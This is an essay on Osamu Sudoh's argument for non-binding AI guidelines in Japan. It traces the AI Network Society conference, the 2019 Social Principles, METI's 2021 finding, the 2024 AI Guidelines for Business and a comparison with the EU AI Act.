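# Osamu Sudoh's case for non-binding AI governance in Japan

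## Sudoh and Japan's first AI principles, 2016–2017

Osamu Sudoh is a Japanese information scholar and economist who has chaired the two government councils behind Japan's founding principles and guidelines on artificial intelligence. From 2016 those councils asked companies to follow published principles voluntarily, and Japan had no general AI statute until 2025. The European Union, by contrast, adopted the AI Act, a binding regulation with fines. Sudoh's own statements of the case for the Japanese approach are brief, and the papers of the bodies he led present it at much greater length, so it is important to distinguish between the two.

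Sudoh earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Tokyo and taught information studies there from 2000 to 2020, according to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's profile *Osamu Sudoh* (2022). By 2022 he was a professor at Chuo University and directed its centre for the ethical, legal and social issues of technology. He chaired the AI Network Society conference, an expert council that the communications ministry set up in October 2016. From May 2018 he also chaired the Cabinet Office council that drafted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in 2019. He sat on the OECD's AI expert group in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 he joined UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics and a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments and specialists.

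Sudoh's scholarship is about networks. In *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Human Co-evolution*, an article for the ministry's journal, he describes society as a system that reorganises itself when people from different networks exchange information. He warns that a closed network tends to concentrate information and authority in a few hands. This view fits with making rules through discussion among many parties, but Sudoh does not make that connection in the article or argue for or against binding rules.

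### Soft law, hard law and advisory councils

Soft law means principles, guidelines and codes that state expected conduct but carry no legal duty or penalty, such as a health ministry's advice to eat more vegetables. Hard law means statutes and regulations, such as speed limits, that create legal duties and usually carry penalties.

In *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says Japan combines non-binding AI guidelines for all sectors with changes to existing regulation in fields such as driving, finance and medicine.

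An advisory council can produce only non-binding rules. The ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) describes Sudoh's conference as a group of advisory experts who study social, economic, ethical and legal issues. Such a group can draft a text, publish it and put it before ministers, but it cannot fine anyone or pass a statute, which takes a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Even the Social Principles of 2019 needed a decision by a government body under the Chief Cabinet Secretary, as Sudoh noted in his *Special Address* (2022), a set of slides for a ministry symposium. The conference could have recommended legislation, but it recommended guidelines instead.

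By June 2017 Sudoh and his deputy led 32 members. They included senior people from NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Microsoft Japan, IBM Japan and Google, as well as professors of law, engineering and economics and the head of a study group on technology for older people. Companies that would have had to comply with a binding rule therefore helped shape the advice on whether to have one.

### The Takamatsu proposal

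On 29 and 30 April 2016, the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, circulated a one-page sheet, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It set out eight principles for developers of AI that will connect to networks: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The ministry modelled its proposal on OECD guidelines on privacy and security, which governments adopt as non-binding recommendations.

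The sheet proposes only a framework that developers take into account, and it does not use the word "non-binding". Two weeks earlier, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) had reported from Tokyo that the government wanted international rules with which developers "will have to comply". The newspaper may have overstated the plan, or the ministry may not yet have settled it. By the following March, Sudoh was describing Takaichi's proposal as non-binding and non-regulatory.

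The other governments agreed to continue the discussion but did not adopt the principles. Takaichi described the outcome this way when she opened the first meeting of Sudoh's conference on 31 October 2016, according to the ministry's *Summary of Proceedings, First Meeting* (2016). She asked the members to turn the principles into draft guidelines by adding explanations, for debate in the G7 and the OECD.

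### The argument inside the conference

At that first meeting, Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a professor of policy studies, argued that nobody could foresee what AI would bring, so the guidelines should set basic principles and leave the details to later generations. Koichi Hori, an engineer, wanted to rely on the market, with buyers coming to prefer AI that followed the guidelines so that developers would profit from complying. Takehiro Ohya, a legal scholar, liked the idea but warned that consumer choice can harm minorities and that some interests, including human rights, should not be open to trade.

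In his one recorded contribution to this exchange, Sudoh said the members should prepare several scenarios so that people could choose rationally among them. He added that building scenarios while aware of what one does not know is very different from building them unaware of it. This is compatible with flexible guidelines, but he did not discuss whether guidelines should be binding. The minutes of the second meeting, in December, record no remarks by him.

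The ministry's officials, who served as the conference's secretariat, went further in *Issues for Drafting the "AI R&D Guidelines"* (2016), a discussion paper for the December meeting. They suggested that legal regulation was premature because AI was still in its infancy. They made this point only about the rules for connecting AI systems to one another, and they left room for later law by saying that governments should hold back at least until the likelihood of harm became marked.

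The same officials also looked for ways to give soft law some force. Governments could write the principles into the conditions for public procurement and research grants. An outside body could certify AI whose developers volunteered evidence of compliance. If a certified system caused damage, the law could reduce the liability of the user who had relied on the certificate. These were proposals for discussion, but they show that people around Sudoh saw the enforcement problem in 2016 and were considering tools other than penalties.

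Industry was divided about who should be responsible. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, argued at the second meeting (*Summary of Proceedings*, 2016) that developers should carry only a limited share of the responsibility because a learning system changes its behaviour in response to its users. Katsunori Tanizaki of Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, whose bank would be a user, objected to passing responsibility on to users in order to leave developers unbound. His objection is serious for any voluntary scheme, since someone else bears the loss from an accident when the developer has no duty.

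### Sudoh's reason for a non-binding text

Sudoh made his clearest statement of the period in *Opening Remarks* (2017), the slides he used to open an international symposium on 13 March 2017. He wrote that networked AI could progress only with innovative research and development and fair competition among suppliers of AI systems and services. To secure both, he argued, governance should in general be "non-regulatory and non-binding" (the original is in Japanese). It should also take account of the technology's characteristics and of how developers, providers, end users and third parties share responsibility.

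Sudoh gave no further argument on the slide. His reasoning assumes that binding rules would slow research or distort competition, but the slide includes no evidence for this. The assumption is easier to accept for research than for competition, because a binding rule applies equally to all firms and can protect a careful company from a rival that saves money by skipping tests. The phrase "in general" leaves room for exceptions, which he did not specify.

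Sudoh made his case while acknowledging AI's dangers. His slides list loss of human control over AI systems, accidents, crime, loss of privacy and the manipulation of voters. He also argued that governance has to be international because a networked system can spread harm across borders at once, and he called for the affected groups to take part, build consensus and share good practice. The need for international governance supports using soft law, since governments can agree on guidelines more easily than on a treaty, but Sudoh did not make that connection explicit on the slides.

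### The draft guidelines of July 2017

The conference published its Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions on 28 July 2017. Its overview of the June draft, *Report 2017 (Draft)* (2017), gives nine principles, and Sudoh's 2022 slides list the same nine for the July text.

| Principle | Request to developers |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together |
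| Transparency | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain results |
| Controllability | Pay attention to the controllability of the system |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through its moving parts |
| Security | Pay attention to the security of the system |
| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties |
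| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy |
| User assistance | Take care that the system supports users and offers them suitable choices |
| Accountability | Make efforts to be accountable to users and other stakeholders |

The principle of collaboration was new. According to the ministry's consultation paper, *Call for Comments on Issues for the "AI R&D Guidelines"* (2017), the secretariat had proposed it to bring out the benefits of linking AI systems, and listed it first. The officials also considered an order that began with the risks.

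The principles use mild verbs, and only the ethics principle is worded as a direct instruction to developers. The explanations also limit the principles' scope. For example, the conference did not expect companies to disclose algorithms, source code or training data under the transparency principle.

The conference gave several reasons for this form. It wanted open discussion to produce an international consensus, with stakeholders sharing the guidelines and good practice as non-binding soft law. It wanted to respect academic freedom, freedom of expression, open research and fair competition, and to balance benefits against risks. It also wanted to stay neutral between technologies and avoid placing an excessive burden on developers. It expected to review the text continually and revise it when needed. Yukiko Tsuchiya, a ministry official, repeated the case for international consensus at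 the WSIS Forum (2018), a United Nations gathering on the information society. She said that guidelines shared by stakeholders across borders would help increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

The international reason for keeping the principles non-binding is close to decisive for this document, because a Japanese draft for debate in the G7 and the OECD could not have bound anyone. But it leaves open what Japan should do at home. The argument that non-binding principles are easier to revise is about speed, since a parliament can also amend a statute, only more slowly. The conference also chose to limit the burden on developers rather than on others, and Tanizaki had already asked who would bear it instead.

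### One principle at work: controllability

Under the controllability principle, the conference asked developers to try to verify and validate their AI systems before release. For a delivery robot that takes instructions over the internet, verification would test whether the system is formally consistent, for example whether the stop command does what the design specifies. Validation would test whether the design is adequate in substance, for example whether the robot stops on a wet pavement with a child in front of it. The conference also asked developers to pay attention to whether people, or another trustworthy AI system, could supervise the robot effectively and step in.

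The secretariat's December paper had made this more concrete. If loss of control was likely, or its likelihood was uncertain, developers would experiment in a closed laboratory, with no connection to outside networks, and assess the risk before the public used the system. Intervention meant stopping, disconnecting or repairing the system. The officials had suggested that developers might be required to take these steps. In the June overview, the conference called its checks "desirable" and asked for supervision only as far as the chosen technology allowed.

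If the company ignored all this, the guidelines provided for no inspector, no fine and no order to withdraw the robot. Sudoh's 2022 slides describe them as a text for developers to consult voluntarily. Ordinary law still applied, so an injured pedestrian could sue, but the conference listed the division of responsibility for AI accidents among its unsolved problems. The roles that the June overview assigns to governments do not include procurement conditions or certification, through which a careless company would have lost some business. The remaining pressures were reputation and habit. The CSIS paper suggests that these may be enough for much of Japanese business, which tends to accept government guidance as a matter of custom. It also notes that guidelines often fail to reach smaller firms and that malicious actors will not follow them.

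G7 ministers mentioned the draft in an annex to their declaration at Turin in September 2017, and the next month Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, who led the conference's committee on the principles, presented it at an OECD conference in Paris, as Sudoh recounted in *Special Address: Towards AI-Ready* (2021). He later wrote in his journal article that many national representatives at such meetings had rated the work highly. This is the chair's own account of how governments received the text, and he offered no evidence on whether any developer had changed a product because of it.

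## Sudoh's argument in the Social Principles council, 2018–2019

The 2017 draft guidelines dealt with developers and came from a single ministry. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office and five ministries set up the Social Principles council to write principles for all of society. Under the council's operating rules, members from industry, academia, government and the public would draft the text for debate in the G7 and the OECD. The members would consult the 2017 draft, the ethical guidelines of Japan's AI research society and principles that Keidanren, the country's main business federation, was still preparing. Sudoh's deputy, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony's computer science laboratory and led the Keidanren task force that was writing its principles. The council met eight times in 2018 and once in February 2019.

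### What Sudoh said about regulation

Sudoh opened the seventh meeting, on 6 November 2018, by citing a front-page report in that morning's Nikkei, a business daily, that the EU was proposing AI ethics guidelines with a strongly regulatory character. These were not the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed only in 2021. Sudoh said that some of the wording looked rather strong and that the council should discuss it carefully once the international picture was clearer. In his personal view, the council should avoid obstructing research, development or use. He said that society also needed governance that worked, and that Japan had to achieve both.

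A little later, while discussing cooperation between universities, companies and government, Sudoh said that regulations that got in its way should go, but that governance still had to protect users. He was calling for the removal of existing obstacles in research, which is a narrower position than opposing any new AI law. When a senior Cabinet Office official said that Japan and the EU should send a common message on AI, Sudoh also agreed that the council should keep the EU's direction in view.

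Sudoh made his plainest statement five weeks later, after another Nikkei story, on 27 November, reported that the council's principles would centre on making companies accountable and mentioned legislation. Worried enquiries followed, and Sudoh told the eighth meeting, on 13 December, that neither the government nor he and Kitano had any such plan. As at the OECD, he said, the basis was to develop best practice with "no binding" (he used the English words) and to build a new society together on those terms. He added that the headline "AI, use rather than regulation" in the Mainichi, another daily, was realistic and expressed the council's current position.

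Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association then asked whether the document the members were writing was like a constitution, a law or a mere guideline, and whether anyone who broke it could be punished. Sudoh replied that it set out ideals and had no binding force. He said it described the present and the next few years, and the council would rewrite it as circumstances changed. He hoped that others would write guidelines to reflect it. He asked the officials whether they agreed, and they did.

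In November 2018, Takao Nitta, a Cabinet Office official, presented a draft that called for a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework", but only for principles for developers and business users. The phrase closely matches Sudoh's slides of March 2017, but in the 2018 minutes it is the secretariat's wording.

In his remarks, Sudoh made three arguments for a non-binding text. He said that the affected groups can work out good practice by talking to one another, that a text without legal force can change as the technology does, and that research and use can go ahead if rules do not obstruct them. He never combined these arguments into a single case, so readers have to infer how they connect.

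### What the council published

The government adopted the Social Principles in March 2019 and put them to the G20, which Japan chaired that year, according to *International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI* (2023), a report from JIPDEC, a Japanese digital-policy foundation. The English text, the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019), starts from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and then sets out seven principles. The council addressed the principles to society, especially legislatures and government bodies.

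| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI must not infringe rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, and people decide for themselves how to use it |
| Education and literacy | Everyone has an equal chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science |
| Privacy | AI that uses personal data respects freedom, dignity and equality, and individuals have a substantial say in managing their data |
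| Security | Society balances benefits against risks and does not depend on one or a few AI systems |
| Fair competition | No country or company exploits a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI treats people without unjustified discrimination, and they receive explanations suited to the situation |
| Innovation | Research crosses borders and sectors, and government reforms regulations that hold AI back |

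The council wrote a single paragraph for developers and business operators, asking them to draw up their own principles, based on the seven, and to comply with them. The December draft had included about six examples of such principles, but the published text has none. Susumu Hirano, who had led the work on the 2017 guidelines, had argued for brevity because Sudoh's other council had already spent a year or two on the subject. Kitano agreed that going over it again would waste time.

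Sudoh's example of bank lending shows the effect of this split most clearly. Executives of large banks had told him that they increasingly relied on AI to assess borrowers. Under the published principles, a rejected applicant should receive an appropriate explanation, covering for example whether the bank used AI and how it obtained the data. But the principles do not specify who must give the explanation or what the applicant can do if nobody does. The bank is free to settle both questions in its own principles.

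The council did not rule out legislation, however. In its passage on governance, it called for flexible and effective measures through both the law and industry's own initiative. "Non-binding" therefore describes only the Social Principles and the international framework for developers' principles.

### Who deliberated

The argument from deliberation depends on who takes part. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2018) and the attendance lists of the fourth, seventh and eighth meetings together name 25 members, including Sudoh and Kitano. The count below uses each member's first-listed affiliation, except for Kitano, who is counted under Sony's laboratory even though the lists put his Keidanren role first.

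| Sector | Members | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 | Sony's laboratory, Yahoo, NTT Data, Sompo Japan, Araya, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, manma, Preferred Networks, Dwango |
| Universities | 6 | Tokyo (4, including Sudoh), Keio, Chuo |
| Public research institutes | 4 | Communications technology, industrial science, statistics, and the RIKEN institute |
| Professional and industry associations | 2 | Japan Medical Association, Japan Deep Learning Association |
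| Law firms | 1 | Nishimura & Asahi |
| Citizens' groups | 1 | A study group on technology for older people |

No trade union, consumer organisation or human rights group had a seat on the Social Principles council, and the privacy regulator's staff attended only as observers. The omission was avoidable, because a later roster of the AI Network Society conference includes an officer of Shufuren, a federation of housewives' associations. Most of the 2018 names appear again in the council's April 2023 roster.

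The gap mattered when the council discussed jobs at its eighth meeting, because nobody in the room could negotiate for workers. The draft welcomed AI as a release from simple and heavy labour. Kitano objected that some people make their living from such work and are good at it, and Hatori mentioned factory assemblers and bank tellers who might want to work and find nothing. Takehiro Ohya, the legal scholar, suggested limiting the sentence to labour that people do not want. Sudoh said that truck drivers would probably disappear in time and that the council had to face this. The published text provides for the re-education of adults but does not directly mention people who lose their jobs to AI.

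The council's deliberation brought in practical knowledge. The December draft required data used in AI to be as complete and fair as possible. Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan said this would stop almost any ordinary company from building an AI system, since sensors leave gaps and some employees will not wear them. Yutaka Kidawara, from the communications technology institute, asked whether adding one dialect to a speech recognition system would oblige his institute, for fairness, to add them all. He proposed judging fairness against the design of the service, and Sudoh welcomed the idea. The published principle accordingly says that people are treated fairly "under AI's design concept".

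Both objections were reasonable, but the change also removed an explicit demand about data, and skewed data is a common source of discrimination. The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka had warned that the public, like the Nikkei, would read the principles as duties on companies. Sudoh agreed that the privacy passage in particular could look very regulatory out of context. Members therefore spent much of the meeting softening a non-binding text, which suggests they expected it to influence companies anyway.

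The need for agreement also kept some subjects out of the principles. In November Noriko Kondo, who ran the study group on technology for older people, asked for a message about a peaceful society without war. Sudoh replied that China and France had openly planned military uses of AI, and that a statement might constrain Japan while a large state ignored it. He later said it was very risky to bring the G20 an item on which countries could not agree, and left the matter pending. The published text has no principle on military use. His reasoning makes sense as diplomacy, but a consensus process will tend to leave out the most contested risks.

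Public consultation only slightly broadened the range of people involved. Between 15 January and 14 February 2019 the Cabinet Office received 115 comments, 23 from eight individuals and 92 from ten organisations, according to the minutes of the February meeting, which Kitano chaired in Sudoh's absence. The organisations that officials named were technology companies and their associations, including Intel, IBM Japan, Fujitsu and Salesforce.

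Business did not always ask for weaker rules. JEITA, an electronics industry association, wanted room for people to intervene in automated systems. Officials drafted a clause allowing this, noting that the EU's draft included something like a stop button, but the members rejected it. Koichi Hori, the engineer, said that in research on avoiding aircraft collisions AI often did better than people, and Kitano argued that inserting a human into a system of proven quality could cause deaths. Kitano's argument is a serious one for systems whose quality someone has verified, but the council did not say who would verify it.

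*Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (Maruyama, 2023) uses quantitative text analysis of the minutes of the eight meetings of 2018 to trace how the principles developed through the topics of each session. The author, M. Maruyama, is not the council member Hiroshi Maruyama. The method is well suited to showing what members talked about and when. It is less suited to showing influence, because a single remark, such as Kidawara's about dialects, can change a clause without taking up much of the record.

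Even with a better balance of members, deliberation would not settle whether rules should be binding, because a parliament can hold hearings and consult the same people before it passes a statute. An argument more specific to soft law would be that companies speak more openly about failures when no regulator can use the information against them. Hori made a similar point when he reported on a G7 conference in Montreal, where he had suggested that countries begin by sharing good practice and information about problems. Sudoh did not develop this argument.

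### Whether easy revision needs soft law

Agile governance means continually reviewing and revising rules as technology and society change. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks asked for it at the November meeting because the technology was moving so fast. Sudoh called it a good proposal that would make an impact at international conferences. By December, the draft no longer included the word "agile". When Maruyama pointed this out, Sudoh said the word had to go back in.

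Nitta and Sudoh used agile governance to mean hard law as well as soft law such as voluntary guidelines. Nitta said the government should keep adapting its regulations and institutions as AI advanced, and Sudoh agreed. Sudoh gave the example of public procurement, which he said Germany was working with the software company SAP to make more agile using AI, whereas the Japanese government had put the word "agile" on paper without acting on it.

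An exchange about self-driving cars gives the best support for keeping rules easy to change. The November draft required people to make the final judgement on whatever AI proposed. Kitano pointed out that, taken literally, this would require a passenger to tell the car when to brake and turn, which would be more dangerous than letting it drive itself. Ohya answered that the decision to ride in the car, or to put it on the road, could count as the human judgement. Maruyama suggested new wording, and in the published version people decide how to use AI. The rule had seemed obviously right but failed within one meeting, and the members could fix it at once because it was only a draft principle.

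But a statute can also allow for corrections. Suppose the Diet required lenders to explain refusals based on AI. It could state the duty in one sentence, let a ministry define an adequate explanation by ordinance, and order a review of the whole law every three years. The ministry could then update the details without a new vote. A non-binding text adds the freedom to change or drop the duty itself just as quickly. That freedom is valuable when nobody yet knows which duties make sense, as was often true in 2018, but it also means that the people the duty protects can lose that protection without a vote in parliament.

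A text that is easy to revise will not necessarily be revised. The council wrote that the principles should change flexibly with technology, society and the state of the world, but it set no date for revision and gave no body the task. During the consultation, some respondents asked the council to state when the principles would be revised, and others wanted stakeholders to take part when the government turned them into policy. Officials deferred both requests. On this point, a law with a fixed review date would have been more dependable than the Social Principles.

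### Whether binding rules obstruct innovation

As in 2017, Sudoh gave no example at these two meetings of an AI rule that had slowed research or use. The best evidence came from Urakawa and Kidawara, whose examples showed how a badly worded requirement could block useful products. Better wording solved both problems, so the examples are stronger evidence against careless drafting than against binding rules.

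The EU text that had worried Sudoh was also a poor example of hard law, because it was a set of guidelines. Nitta noted that, if the Nikkei was right, the proposals included compulsory liability insurance. But after EU experts published their draft in December, Japanese officials compared it with Japan's and told the February meeting that the contents were broadly the same. The EU draft added a checklist and more detail on compensation and on building safeguards into design, while only the Japanese draft had principles on fair competition and innovation.

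*International Trends in AI Principles and the Characteristics of Japan's AI Principles* (2023), a paper in a Keio University journal, compared the communications ministry's principles with those of other bodies and found that items that appear identical sometimes differ in content.

The council also heard an opposing argument from Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN, who said that people distrust AI when they cannot tell what it is doing, and that companies then find it hard to introduce. An economy ministry official similarly said in December that accountability could build the trust a new technology needs before society will use it. Sudoh called trust an extremely important concept. If Nakagawa and the official were right, a duty to explain or test AI could increase its use, and regulation and innovation would conflict less than the Mainichi headline implied.

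Sudoh's account of accountability suggests how he hoped to create trust without such a duty. He traced the idea to bookkeeping. Feudal lords used ledgers to track their land and people, he said, and democracy reversed this, so that citizens now ask those in power to show their books. He thought an AI company could likewise earn trust by opening its books, without releasing detailed technical data. His example was Japan's Board of Audit, but the Board is a state auditor with legal powers, whereas a company that opens its books voluntarily can choose what to disclose.

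### The link to the OECD principles

While the council was drafting its principles, Sudoh and Hirano were helping the OECD's AI expert group prepare principles for member governments. Sudoh attended the group's second meeting, in Paris on 12 November 2018, and reported back in December. Like his own council, the group was working on human-centred values, well-being, transparency, fairness and accountability. He said that the United States, unenthusiastic at first, was now cooperating, and that a member from MIT had called the Japanese work excellent. Cabinet Office officials told the February meeting that he and Hirano had contributed Japan's principles to the group's discussions.

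The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation. The vocabulary they share with Japan's principles is consistent with Japanese influence but does not prove it, since the EU and several other bodies were using the same terms. Sudoh also drew on the OECD's draft, telling his council that its own draft should include more on governance and do more to encourage industry because the OECD's was stronger on both. He cited the OECD as a precedent for "no binding" while helping to write its text, so the OECD's choice of a non-binding form is not independent support for his view.

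## Guidelines in Japan and binding law in Europe, 2019–2024

By mid-2019 Japan and the EU had similar AI principles, but they began to differ over how to get companies to follow them. The European Commission suggested binding rules for high-risk AI in February 2020 and proposed a law in April 2021. In Japan, the economy ministry made the fullest official case for staying with guidelines. It relied on an expert group chaired by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo, and Sudoh was not a member.

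### The economy ministry's finding of 2021

In July 2021, the ministry set out the group's conclusions in *AI Governance in Japan* (METI 2021). The ministry considered legal duties that apply to AI in every sector ("horizontal" requirements) "unnecessary at the moment". Fields such as cars and medicine could keep making their own rules.

The ministry argued that legislation cannot keep up with AI and that detailed rules of conduct can hold back innovation. It concluded that government should set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. The Social Principles of 2019 already supplied the goals, but companies that tried to turn them into in-house rules had found them too abstract and wanted practical guidance. Making that guidance binding would create another set of detailed rules, so the ministry recommended guidelines without legal force.

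To support the finding itself, the ministry cited industry opinions and its hope of improving consumers' understanding of AI. The industry opinions were largely comments companies had sent to the European Commission in 2020. Most companies liked soft law, and none supported binding rules for all AI. But many accepted binding rules for high-risk uses in principle, if the EU defined those uses carefully. The ministry therefore had good evidence against binding rules for all AI, but much less against the narrower rules the EU chose.

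European governments were also divided. That January, METI noted in its interim report, *AI Governance in Japan, ver. 1.0* (2021), that 14 EU states, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden, had urged the Commission to look to soft law.

The ministry conceded that companies might have too little reason to use a voluntary guideline, and it suggested giving those that respected the principles extra points in government procurement, as officials had proposed in 2016. It also acknowledged that victims might get no compensation when nobody could show whose negligence had caused the damage, but it left both problems for later.

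The ministry also drew on a separate study group, which argued that heavier penalties do not prevent accidents that a company could not have avoided even with its best efforts. The group suggested that a committee investigate such accidents and that prosecutors defer charges, so that companies would be more willing to hand over information. But deferring charges only encourages companies to cooperate if they could otherwise be prosecuted, so the proposal depends on hard law.

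### One set of guidelines, and Sudoh's remarks as chair

In April 2024 the two ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged the 2017 guidelines for developers, the communications ministry's 2019 guidelines on using AI, and the economy ministry's 2022 guidelines on corporate governance. The communications ministry calls the merged guidelines "non-binding soft law". They cover developers, providers and business users, and their annexes include checklists and worked cases.

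Sudoh still chaired the Social Principles council according to its roster of April 2023, and the council held a session on generative AI that year. On 14 March 2024, the AI Network Society conference and the economy ministry's group met jointly to approve the draft of the merged guidelines. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Summary of Proceedings, Joint Meeting* (2024) records Sudoh's views on the guidelines in his closing remarks as one of the chairs.

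Sudoh called the worksheets and checklists important for people who make or run AI products. He noted that many members had called the guidelines a "living document", and said he was already discussing new versions with officials. He wanted deeper thought about more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, which the OECD was examining.

He also described his own project with Shizuoka Prefecture and Microsoft, a disaster-relief system in which a language model looks up non-public documents before it answers. He said the system had been extremely difficult to build and that governing such systems would need flexible discussion among government, business, civil society and lawyers. These remarks resemble two of his arguments from 2018, for deliberation and easy revision. The summary does not include the third, that rules should not obstruct research and use.

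Sudoh came closest to discussing legal form when he mentioned the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights. He described it as an extremely detailed guideline, though not legal regulation. This suggests he wanted more specific soft law, but he did not say why it should remain non-binding.

Other members were more direct about the weakness of the approach. Shimamura said that companies could choose to ignore the guidelines even when they handled high-risk AI, and asked for incentives such as official certification. Shibata valued the soft-law approach but said it was becoming clearer which conduct needed hard law.

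Susumu Hirano, Sudoh's deputy, said he had told international meetings that soft law works in Japan, citing how people wore masks during the pandemic without a legal order. He added that companies now had to build a record of compliance as evidence that soft law works for AI.

### The EU AI Act as adopted

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, and it entered into force that August. In *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation*, Yoshinaga (2024) says the Act grades duties by risk and that most of its provisions concern high-risk systems. The fines below are the maximums in Articles 99 and 101 of the Act, given as a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, but smaller companies generally face the lower one.

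| Category | Examples | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful social scoring, manipulation, emotion recognition at work | Do not sell or use | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk systems | AI in medical devices, hiring, lending | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, assessment before sale | €15 million or 3% |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | €15 million or 3% |
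| General-purpose models | Large language models | Technical documentation, copyright compliance, summary of training content | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No specific duties | None |

Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models late, after scientists warned that a law based on each system's intended purpose would miss models with many purposes. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against attack, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents.

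National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. The Act exempts military AI and AI for scientific research. It covers companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there or whose systems produce output for use there, so many Japanese companies have to comply.

### A hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview, and an employer uses it to turn someone down.

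EU law classifies this tool as a high-risk system. Before selling it, the company must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. The company must then carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets the legal requirements.

The lawyer Hiroyuki Sambe explained the draft law's version of this step in *AI Regulation in the EU, the US and China* (2023). Under the draft, an outside body would assess safety-related products and some biometric systems, but the maker of a hiring tool would assess its own. The adopted Act kept that arrangement. The company signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product complies, and no outsider has to examine the tool first. A national authority can later demand the documents, order corrections or take the tool off the market.

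Japan's AI Guidelines for Business recommend similar precautions, and the ministries included recruitment AI as a worked example in the annexes. The seller may ignore these precautions, and no authority checks whether it has followed them, but an employer can require them in its contract. The main difference before sale is that the European seller must produce evidence that an authority can later use against it.

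The difference is larger for the rejected applicant. Under the EU Act, the employer must tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the decision significantly affects an applicant's rights, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the part the AI played. The applicant can also complain to the national authority. The Act does not provide compensation, so the applicant would have to seek it under other laws.

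A Japanese job applicant has to rely on laws that are not specifically about AI. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information lets companies use personal data only for purposes they have disclosed and generally requires consent before they pass it to others, according to the International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*. In June 2023 the data protection regulator warned that entering personal data into an AI system may break the law if the system keeps the data or reuses it for training. An employer that pastes applications into a chatbot could therefore break the law. Applicants can ask to see their data and, in some circumstances, make the company stop using it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, whether or not the employer uses AI.

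None of these laws gives the applicant a general right to learn why the software scored them poorly. The applicant could sue for negligence, but Hiroki Habuka points out in CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency* that negligence is hard to prove when AI output is unpredictable and its causes are hard to trace. Japan's product liability law eases the burden of proof but covers only tangible objects, so it may apply to a robot but not to hiring software.

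A European seller that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while a Japanese seller faces no fine for ignoring the guidelines. Japanese companies can be fined up to ¥100 million for disobeying an order from the data protection regulator, but that fine applies to misusing data, not to selling an untested tool.

The EU set the hiring duties to start in August 2026, but the Commission later proposed postponing them. Binding duties also need enforcement. According to Yoshinaga, New York City's law requiring employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring reportedly does not work very well.

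### The case that voluntary rules fail

Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, raised the enforcement objection in the communications ministry's own journal. In *Do AI Principles Work?* (Shimpo, 2020), he predicted that publishing AI principles would become fashionable and that companies would copy one another's texts without changing what they did.

His evidence was the history of privacy policies in Japan. Many companies had published identical policies, and at one time some had left in the name of the company they copied from. Shimpo explained that the policies became meaningless because a company faced no penalty when its practice differed from its policy, as long as it met its separate legal duties to give notice. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as deception and take action.

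He proposed either writing AI principles into a basic law or requiring companies to publish their own principles and holding them to what they published. Under the second proposal, companies would choose their own commitments, so it would be hard to object that the government was imposing unsuitable rules. But a company could protect itself by promising very little.

Shimpo went further in *A Theory of AI Regulation* (Shimpo, 2023), where he criticised Japan's habit of avoiding legal regulation. He said that some warnings about lost innovation were imaginary, because no actual innovation was being blocked. He proposed a Japanese system of conformity assessment, backed by statute, and a new AI commission. Companies would have to meet technical standards before selling AI and show a mark of compliance, as makers of electrical goods already do in Japan. He wanted to keep voluntary effort and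 apply the compulsory standards at the point of sale. This partly answers Sudoh's worry about research, although compliance costs could still discourage a small company from developing a product.

Sambe put the objection to a business audience in February 2023. He said the EU, the United States and Canada were all preparing AI laws, and asked whether Japan would take a separate approach while the other leading democracies acted together. He argued that similar laws would make it easier for Japanese companies to export and for foreigners to invest in Japan.

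The prediction has not held up well. Sambe expected the US Congress to pass a data privacy bill that would cover AI, but it did not. In 2024 Yoshinaga could name only the EU as having a comprehensive binding law, while Britain, Israel and Singapore, like Japan, relied mainly on soft law or existing rules.

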